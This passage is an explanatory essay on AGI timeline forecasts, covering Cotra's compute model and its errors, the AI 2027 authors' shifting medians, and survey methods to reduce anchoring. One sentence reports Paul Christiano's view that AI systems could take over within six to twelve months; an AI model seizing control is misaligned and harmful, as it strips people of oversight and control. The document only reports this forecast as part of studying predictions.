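Alexander describes the gap as about twelve factors of ten and says Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 12 / log10(3.6), or about 22 years from 2020. The full model uses many possible requirements and doesn't assume constant growth, so its median is different, at 2052.

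### Thirty years ahead

Yudkowsky makes the comparison with Platt's law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in a dialogue with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. His character attributes the model's thirty-year forecast to "tunable underdetermined parameters", and the imaginary Open Philanthropy replies with a reproachful "Eliezer", so Yudkowsky evidently knew the remark was a jibe.

The standard reply is that Cotra's forecast being close to thirty years has no bearing on any step of her model. It could only be evidence about how she chose her inputs, and even then it would be weak evidence. Suppose a modeler who was steering toward thirty years would always land between 25 and 35, while one who wasn't would be equally likely to land on any whole number of years from 10 to 50. The second modeler would still land between 25 and 35 about 27% of the time, so someone who had thought there was a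 10% chance that Cotra was steering should raise it to about 29%.

Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on the available hardware, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much hardware AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. Only the available hardware is easy to graph. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010 and that this would bring strong AI. Yudkowsky judges that Moravec got the hardware almost exactly right, but strong AI did not arrive.

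He also used the history of computer Go to test the model's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. If that were true, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players a decade later. He found this absurd. If he was right, algorithms had been improving much faster than the model assumed, and its forecast date for AGI was too late.

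### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's retrospective supports Yudkowsky on how fast algorithms would improve, though not on his expectation that a new paradigm would overtake the existing one. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's figures for spending and the price of computation were close, but she did not account for companies also training their models for longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year. The actual rate was 200%, which over five years compounds to a factor of 243 rather than about 4.

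Cotra wrote that she had spent less time thinking about algorithmic progress than about any of the model's other main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation successive image-recognition systems needed to match one from 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, equivalent to a 68% gain in efficiency each year. Cotra expected slower progress on general AI because researchers can't optimize for it directly as they can for a benchmark, so she used the published halving times as "anchoring points" and lengthened them.

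This is anchoring and adjustment in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, and she described it openly. Unusually, she adjusted away from the right answer. The table shows how much this mattered, using the simple formula and a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. The first three rows differ only in the input for algorithms.

| Yearly progress in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective computation | Wait from 2020 |
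|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's input) | 3.6× | 22 years |
| 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted) | 4.7× | 18 years |
| 3.0× (Epoch AI's later figure) | 8.3× | 13 years |
| 3.0×, with the growth in computation corrected too | 10.7× | 12 years |

Changing the assumed rate of progress moves the forecast date by almost nine years. Cotra's adjustment to the rate accounts for less than four of those years, and the rate she started from accounts for the rest. Her starting rate was too low because it came from matching a 2012 image classifier, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. The rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks.

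Critics had paid more attention to the anchors, particularly the evolutionary one, which treats every animal except nematode worms as negligible. But a tenfold error in the computation requirement changes the date by less than two years when effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year. Alexander found that using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that can plan for hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates.

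The full models are also very sensitive to the growth rate. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a median of 2030.

### Did the date come first?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. He argued that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted some other input to keep the date reasonable. Alexander replied that he had considered this but believed it less after looking into it. Only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so Cotra had little choice of estimate, and even rounding the study's figure up would have left her date much too late.

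The commenter answered that the model had other adjustable inputs. In 2022 Cotra had listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none of them was simply faster progress in algorithms. So in 2020 there had been reasonable ways to get an earlier date, and she hadn't used them. One person who changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate got a median of about 2030. He said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way around.

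Alexander also notes that Cotra's smaller errors went in the same direction as the large one. We would expect this if she had been aiming for a respectable date, but three independent errors would also all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. A preference for a later date could most clearly have affected the adjustment for algorithms, which changed the forecast by less than four years, by the table's arithmetic. Alexander is not a neutral judge of forecasting models, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, but his point about the single study is easy to check and seems right.

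Cotra's own explanation fits the evidence hypothesis less well. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gives transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen surprisingly fast progress. But she attributed the changes mostly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events. Part of the revision therefore came from redefining the event, and part could have come from her colleagues' influence. The revision came before ChatGPT, so the public reaction to ChatGPT can't explain it. Her horizon fell from 32 years to 18, so by then she was not following Platt's law, if she ever had been.

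### The medians behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, never agreed on a median. In November 2025 they added a note reminding readers that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031 when *AI 2027* was published. For a "superhuman coder", an earlier milestone, the group's model gave December 2028 and Lifland said 2030.

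The most likely year comes before the median whenever a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

Journalists who compare the first number with the second will report a three-year delay even if she hasn't changed her mind. Something like this happened in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others for comparing the old most likely year with new medians. They also mistook the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs.

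The authors had moved to later dates, though by less than the headlines implied. In July 2025, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2033 after the authors corrected errors in their model. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

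The AI Futures Project, a research group formed by *AI 2027*'s authors, then moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It cited new models' results on METR's time-horizon tests and a shorter estimate of the horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The doubling time came mainly from measurements, but the required horizon was a judgment.

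The group also gave some weight to AI company researchers who said automated research was coming even sooner. This was a sensible use of other people's opinions, and the group was unusually explicit about it.

Their distributions were very wide at the time. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's years were 2028 and 2165. But almost all of that width was on the late side, which doesn't protect a forecaster from being surprised by fast progress. Cotra had the same problem, since she gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research had warned in 2022 that her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for inputs like algorithmic progress.

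### Anchoring on an input

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a simpler method based on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that the excess over 1× was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20×. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

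The date this method gives depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treated 1.04× as roughly a lower bound for current uplift, because METR had found an uplift between 1.04× and 1.2× in a study that it thought was biased downward. If the true value were 1.04×, the excess over 1× would have to double 8.9 times, and the date would be almost two years later, in April 2030.

Kokotajlo's doubling time shows how a forecast date can depend on colleagues' opinions even when nobody mentions a date. Anthropic's surveys of its employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. He used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought the true figure was longer than the surveys implied. That added six months to the forecast. He may well have been right to defer, since employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But an observer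 who treated his date and Lifland's as independent would count some of Lifland's opinion twice.

By then the group had three ways to calculate the date, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and all three gave similar answers. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so the agreement could have come from his general sense of how close AGI was. The AI Futures Project admitted in a footnote that its members might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

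The published forecasts also differed from the calculated dates. Lifland again chose a later date than the model's, in case the model contained unknown mistakes, and pointed out that his similar correction in 2025 now looked right. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too high. These adjustments follow no formula, so they are as open to anchoring as any survey answer.

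### Back to 2027

In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The agreement among the three methods in August was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

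The authors then moved their dates substantially earlier. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a "superhuman AI researcher" was the end of 2028. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. By 10 November, all of the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

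By the tests for anchoring, this is one of the better cases of a forecast responding to news. The authors had recorded their expectations beforehand, the result was far outside them, and the dates moved in the direction the result implied. The authors had also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so each revision would have been hard to predict from the one before. Their return to the year in their famous title is suspicious, but people anchored on 2027 would probably not have spent more than a year forecasting later dates.

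The size of the revision is more questionable than its direction. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3× to 3×. If AI caused 80% of a 1.3× speedup, its contribution would be about 1.2×. Lifland and colleagues used that same value for May 2026, so in that case they would have learned little new information. The group's methods also disagreed more than they had in August. Extrapolating engineers' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, while the full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations with a 1.7× speedup.

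### Did other forecasters follow?

If *AI 2027* had anchored other forecasters, their dates should have moved toward 2027 after April 2025. The median for Metaculus's harder question instead moved later by almost three years between February 2025 and February 2026. Greenblatt also became more doubtful about very short timelines in August 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years if the time horizon kept doubling every 170 days. Both changes were reasonable responses to a year in which AI improved steadily without a large jump.

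The authors' dates have still become reference points for some specialists. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster described his views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely at his own numbers, he decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones, and added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Someone who places himself between two well-known forecasts before consulting his own estimate is doing roughly what the wheel-of-fortune subjects did, although these forecasts, unlike the wheel's numbers, contain real information.

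Many people moved toward earlier dates in November 2026, apparently in response to METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected their revisions about a week after the AI Futures Project revised its own forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Many others were skeptical. The revisions came too close together to tell who was responding to the report and who was following the AI Futures Project.

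The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings, but then decided that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. In Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that METR's report is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but not about whether automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats top experts at everything. Most people with later dates dispute the second claim. They might think, for example, that AI will still have to wait for data from fields outside AI research. On his argument, a forecaster who expected such a delay could accept everything in the report and move their date for automated research earlier, but would have no reason to shorten the gap between that date and superintelligence.

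## Asking for a date with less anchoring, and correcting for what remains

Forecasters who revise their dates in public, as many did in November 2026, can easily influence one another. Survey designers can prevent much of this, since they control what people see and when they answer. Researchers have tested most of the steps below on subjects like hotel prices, starfish and general knowledge, and hardly any on AGI.

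### Before anyone answers

The event has to be one that somebody could later judge to have happened or not. In a pilot survey about AI speeding up its own development, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute carefully defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective computation (hardware and algorithms combined) grows as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Participants' written explanations still suggested that some had understood the terms differently.

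LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The question ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. titotal worked out that the best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects most of the panel to recognize it if it happens, should answer about 35% if the score uses squared errors and about 20% if it uses absolute errors. titotal suggested asking each panelist directly for the scenario's probability, and also for the panel's most likely verdict and the share of the panel that will agree with her if the scenario happens. The institute could score the last two answers.

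A pilot test catches only some misreadings. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed the wording. One participant put the density of a coral-eating starfish at 60 per survey tow, realized he had been thinking of a percentage, and changed it to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14. Nobody will correct a similar mistake about AGI for years, so survey designers have to find it by asking people to explain the question in their own words.

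A clear definition removes only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A long definition also takes effort to read, and it's unclear whether that makes anchoring worse. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found stronger anchoring when people had more to keep in mind. Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 people that found no such effect. A sensible compromise is a one-paragraph definition, repeated next to the answer box.

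The designers should also include one question asking which published dates each respondent knows. An analyst can then check whether people who know Kurzweil's 2029 forecast answer differently from people who don't. A difference wouldn't prove anchoring, because people who know his date probably also follow AI more closely. The question should be open-ended, since a list would teach people the dates. It should go on a sign-up form weeks before the survey, or at the end when respondents can no longer change their answers, so that it doesn't remind them of the dates just before they make their forecasts.

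Survey designers should keep dates off the form. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after a correction for publication bias. If individual AGI dates have a standard deviation of 25 years, an effect that size would be about 20 years. A date in an invitation email probably has much less effect, because anchoring was weaker or absent when people had seen a number without comparing their answer with it. The effect also varies by subject. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments.

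Partial fixes don't help much. In the preregistered study, putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little difference. Paying people for accuracy did little either, though the larger meta-analysis found signs of weaker anchoring in studies with incentives. Röseler found no evidence that warning people about anchoring reduces it.

Hiding dates deprives respondents of information they could have used. Hemming and colleagues included past data and trends only if they were already public and the question needed them. An AGI survey could collect one answer, show respondents charts of computing costs and benchmark scores, and then collect a second.

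### Private answers before discussion

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare three procedures that organizations have used in more than a hundred commissioned studies. In all three, each expert first writes down an estimate and the reasons for it alone, so that nobody starts from the most forceful person's number. The procedures differ in what happens next:

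- In Cooke's classical model, the experts don't discuss their answers. An analyst combines them, giving more weight to people who did well on test questions with known answers.
- In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), a facilitator leads a discussion until the group agrees on one distribution.
- In IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), the experts see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them, and privately answer again. An analyst then averages the second answers.

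The Delphi method resembles IDEA but usually omits the discussion. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show which of the three procedures works best. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five procedures for health care because there was no firm guidance on which to use.

In the Great Barrier Reef study, a trial of IDEA, 36 of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after the discussion became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved, though only slightly. The share of true values that fell inside the groups' 80% intervals rose from 69% to 77%. But no control group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

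The participants anchored strongly on their own first answers. They typically changed their best estimates on only three of the 13 questions that Hemming and colleagues could score. Giving a first answer in private therefore protects people from other people's numbers but ties them to their own. A survey with two rounds should publish both, so that readers can see what people thought independently and how far the discussion moved them.

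The procedure took five weeks by email. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. The average of all 58 was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. For AGI, a dozen carefully questioned forecasters might give as good a date as a few hundred quickly questioned ones, though measuring the effect of wording still takes hundreds.

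### A range before a single year

Someone who first settles on 2040 may then choose a range by moving a little way in each direction. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* describes an "outside-in" order meant to prevent this. The expert first gives the absolute limits, then a more realistic range and her confidence that it contains the true value, and finally the most plausible value. For AGI, the limits would be the earliest and latest arrival years she could believe, and she could answer "never" for the latest.

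A similar four-step method asks for a realistic low value, a realistic high value, a best guess and the person's confidence in the range. In a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. The researchers called this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, though people were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points.

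Asking for a range before a best estimate may do very little by itself. Users of these methods had assumed that this order improves the best estimate, but nobody seems to have tested it before *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. Its experiments found no consistent gain in accuracy, and the order didn't affect how often the ranges contained the true value. Outside-in questions take almost no extra effort, so they are still worth using, but survey designers shouldn't rely on them to remove anchoring.

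There is better evidence for asking about the whole distribution. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 people about hotel prices in Rome. Some were first asked whether the average price was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 2.4 times larger when people gave only an average than when they described how the prices were spread. If the same ratio held for AGI, an anchor that got 30% of the weight when people were asked for a single date would get about 12% when they were asked for the distribution.

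The distributions were still anchored. They leaned toward the number people had seen, whether low or high, and were narrower than those of a control group that saw neither. The method also takes longer, since Holm and colleagues had to explain averages, distributions and histograms, and participants had to answer questions about them correctly before continuing.

Surveys often collect a distribution by having people place chips in bins, for example twenty chips worth 5% each. The bins affect the result, because people give a higher total probability to an event when it is split into parts. A form with separate bins for 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 and a single bin for 2031 to 2050 would push the forecast earlier. A designer could randomly vary the bins and check how far the median moves.

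### Several wordings at once

Like designers of AGI surveys, health economists choose between two ways of asking experts for estimates. In a fixed-interval method, experts get ranges of values and say how likely each is, as in a fixed-years question. In a variable-interval method, they get probabilities and supply the values. According to *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, health economists mostly chose a method based on pilots, earlier use and how easy experts found it. One team preferred fixed intervals because earlier research suggested that this method gave more spread-out distributions.

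Nobody knows which type of question gets closer to the truth about AGI, and in ESPAI the choice shifts the forecast date by well over a decade. It is best to assign the types at random and report the result for each. A survey should also randomly vary the years or probabilities it lists. One group could give the chance of AGI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and another the chance within 15, 30 and 60. If the second group's curve lies later, people were responding partly to where a year fell in the list.

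Each extra version of the question makes the groups smaller. Suppose 400 people answer and their dates have a standard deviation of 25 years. The standard error of the average is 1.25 years for the whole sample and 2.5 years for each of four equal groups, so a difference of five years between two groups could easily be chance. With a small panel, it would be better to give each member both wordings, a week or two apart and in random order, and ask them to explain any conflict between their answers.

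### Parts, conditions and counterarguments

A forecaster who knows a famous date for AGI probably doesn't know one for earlier milestones. A survey can ask when AI will complete a month-long research project as well as a human expert, and then how much longer AGI will take. Someone who agrees with Tadepalli about automated research could give an early date for the project and a long gap after it.

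In METR's pilot, eight experts gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. A condition about a benchmark of day-long tasks gave participants little new information, since many of them already expected AI to pass it by 2027.

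The pilot also asked about four extreme changes in society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. These results come from only 18 people, but they suggest that the groups disagreed less about AI research than about its effects.

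Splitting a question can also create an error. If AGI requires five steps and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, meaning "probably", the chance of all five is only 33%, though she may never have believed that AGI was unlikely. The survey should therefore ask for the overall probability too, and show her both figures. It should be short. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that twenty questions is a reasonable day's work, though nobody had measured how quality falls as the number of questions rises.

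The last step before people submit a forecast is to have them argue against their own number, which psychologists call "considering the opposite". In two studies, one with experts in a real-world setting, anchors had less effect on people who had to think of reasons why the anchor was inappropriate. In another experiment, people made a second estimate after imagining that their first was wrong. The average of the two was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without that instruction. In the preregistered study of 1,968 people, debiasing also reduced anchoring, unlike the warnings that Röseler studied.

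An AGI survey could ask, "Suppose you learn that your date is fifteen years too late. What probably happened?" It should then ask the same about a date that is fifteen years too early, because asking about only one direction would push people that way. This takes a few minutes, and an analyst can learn from the answers what each forecaster thinks the date depends on. It may not change many dates, since Muehlhauser found that people kept their timelines even after he had apparently changed their minds about the reasons. Hanea and colleagues still list "Does de-biasing work?" among the open questions for surveys of experts.

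### Checking the answers and combining them

Some combinations of answers are inconsistent. A person's probability of AGI can't fall as the deadline gets later, a special case can't be more likely than the general one, and conditional probabilities have to fit with unconditional ones. For example, METR's superforecasters gave acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if AI outperformed people on month-long projects. Together, these figures imply that the condition has at most a 44% chance (8/18), and less if acceleration could also happen without it. They are group medians, so this is only a rough guide, but the same calculation works for one person's answers.

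When someone's answers conflict, the analyst should send them back to that person, because fixing them without asking means deciding which one to trust. This takes another round of emails, and more people drop out.

To combine answers to differently worded questions, the analyst needs a full probability curve for each person. ESPAI fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, but the distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't match all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that pass through every answer, and the result for the group barely changed.

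The choice between the mean and the median matters more. Suppose five forecasters give AGI a 0%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 10%, 50%, 90%, 95% and 100% chance by 2080. The mean rises from 33% to 69% and the median from 10% to 90%. A curve built from medians is steeper, so the forecast looks more certain. Adamczewski found this pattern in every ESPAI question he plotted.

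His pooled date of 2073 gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight. The table compares it with the results he reproduced using ESPAI's method of averaging probabilities.

| ESPAI 2023 answers | Combined by | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL only | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

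The pooled range is narrower than either of the others, even though pooling two sets of answers that are decades apart should widen it. This happens because the median ignores how far away the most extreme answers are. The range from 2048 to 2103 describes a typical respondent and understates the group's uncertainty. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability.

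Another candidate is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it is about 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. It doesn't work for ESPAI because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the combined forecast zero.

No method of averaging removes anchoring. Suppose people's own forecasts are spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, but a random fifth of the group answers 2029 because Kurzweil did. The mean falls from 2050 to about 2046, and the median from 2050 to 2045. The analyst should publish both, with separate results for each question wording, so readers can see how much the date depends on the wording and the type of average.

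Weighting people by their accuracy on test questions usually improves the combined forecast in other fields, according to Hanea and colleagues, but the test questions have to require the same kind of thinking as the real question. Forecasting AI benchmarks may not require the same kind of thinking as forecasting AGI, since AI Digest's readers who expected HLMI after 2030 did as well on benchmark forecasts as those who expected it sooner, so equal weights are safer for AGI. Weights based on reputation would be worse. Hanea and colleagues advise against using citations, self-ratings or peer ratings, and in the Great Barrier Reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.

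### Measuring the pull of a date

To measure anchoring directly, an analyst can run the experiment that nobody seems to have published, in which random halves of a sample see different AGI dates. One half has to say whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030, and the other half whether it will arrive before or after 2060. Everyone then gives a date. As with the wheel of fortune, the simplest model treats each answer as a weighted average:

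answer = (1 − w) × private date + w × date shown

Here w is the pull, the share of the weight that goes to the date on the form. Suppose the halves' mean answers are 2040 and 2049. The dates shown were 30 years apart and the answers are 9 years apart, so

w = (2049 − 2040) / (2060 − 2030) = 0.3

private date = (2040 − 0.3 × 2030) / 0.7 ≈ 2044

With 300 people in each half and a standard deviation of 25 years, the standard error is about 0.07 for the pull and 1.5 years for the private date. With 50 in each half, the standard error of the pull rises to 0.17, and the analyst couldn't be confident that there was any pull.

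If the model is right, a third group that sees no date should average about 2044. That group would give the private date without any algebra, so the experiment is mainly useful for measuring how strongly a date pulls people's answers. That measurement helps correct for dates people knew before the survey, which no form can hide. If everyone in the third group had given 30% of the weight to Kurzweil's 2029, their average without it would be about 2051. With a weight of 10%, it would be 2046. Nobody knows the right weight, so the analyst should report the whole range.

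The calculation assumes that the date on the form carries no information. If respondents suspect that the organizers chose 2030 for a reason, they may sensibly move toward it, and the analyst would mistake this for bias. The form should therefore state that a computer picked the date at random. But random anchors tend to have weaker effects, as Holm and colleagues note, so the measurement probably underestimates the pull of a famous date.

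The correction also assumes that an anchor pulls answers by the same fraction of its distance, however far away it is. A group shown 2090 can test this, since the model predicts a mean answer of 2058. A mean of 2050 would imply that people partly dismiss a date they find absurd, and that the corrected date depends on which years the analyst chose as anchors. In the preregistered study, more extreme anchors had larger effects, which is consistent with the model but doesn't show that the relationship is linear.

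The assumption most likely to fail is that the strength of the pull is unrelated to people's private dates. Suppose half the sample privately expects AGI in 2030 and ignores the date on the form, while the other half expects it in 2060 and gives the form's date 60% of the weight. The true average is 2045. The group shown 2030 would average 2036 and the group shown 2060 would average 2045, so the pull would again come out as 0.3. But the formula would give a private date of about 2039, six years too early. The group shown no date would average 2045, which would reveal the error.

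*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* reports that individual scores are too noisy, so an analyst can't correct for anchoring by measuring it separately in each person. Measuring it in subgroups is more practical, for example among people who say they have thought a great deal about AGI and among those who say they haven't. The preregistered study found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about a subject.

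Anchors can still affect people's answers two weeks later, so a panel like LEAP should run the experiment on people who won't be answering its regular questions soon, and tell them afterward that the dates were random.

### When to leave the answers alone

If a respondent moved toward 2029 after reading a good argument for it, correcting their forecast for anchoring would discard what they learned. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to AGI forecasts carry real information, including trends in computing power, investments by companies with money at stake, and the regular improvement in performance with scale.

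A survey can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the date attached to it by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group sees neither, one sees the argument without the date, and one sees both. Suppose the argument alone moves the average forecast four years earlier, and the argument with its date moves it six years earlier. Anchoring accounts for at most the extra two years, and some of that shift may be reasonable, because people can infer from the date how strong its author thinks the argument is. The analyst should not correct for the first four years.

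Correction is also a mistake when nobody has measured the anchoring effect in a similar group with a similar question. Borrowing the 36% from the wheel of fortune experiment would change an AGI date by several years based on a question about African countries. Analysts who correct a forecast should print the original answers next to the corrected ones, because otherwise people will remember the corrected date and anchor on it.

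### Judging a published forecast

A reader who comes across a new date for AGI can ask:

- What exactly has to happen by that date, and who will decide whether it has?
- Is it the median, the most likely year, or a date that assumes AGI will arrive at all?
- When do the forecasters put the 10% and 90% chances?
- Did people name years or probabilities, and which years or probabilities were on the form?
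- What dates could they see when they answered, including the group's own median?
- Did they answer privately first, and are those answers public?
- How far does the date move if the analyst uses the median instead of the mean, or the mean instead of the median?
- If a model produced the date, which inputs did someone choose by judgment, and had they already seen the result?
- What did the same forecasters say a year ago, and what have they learned since?
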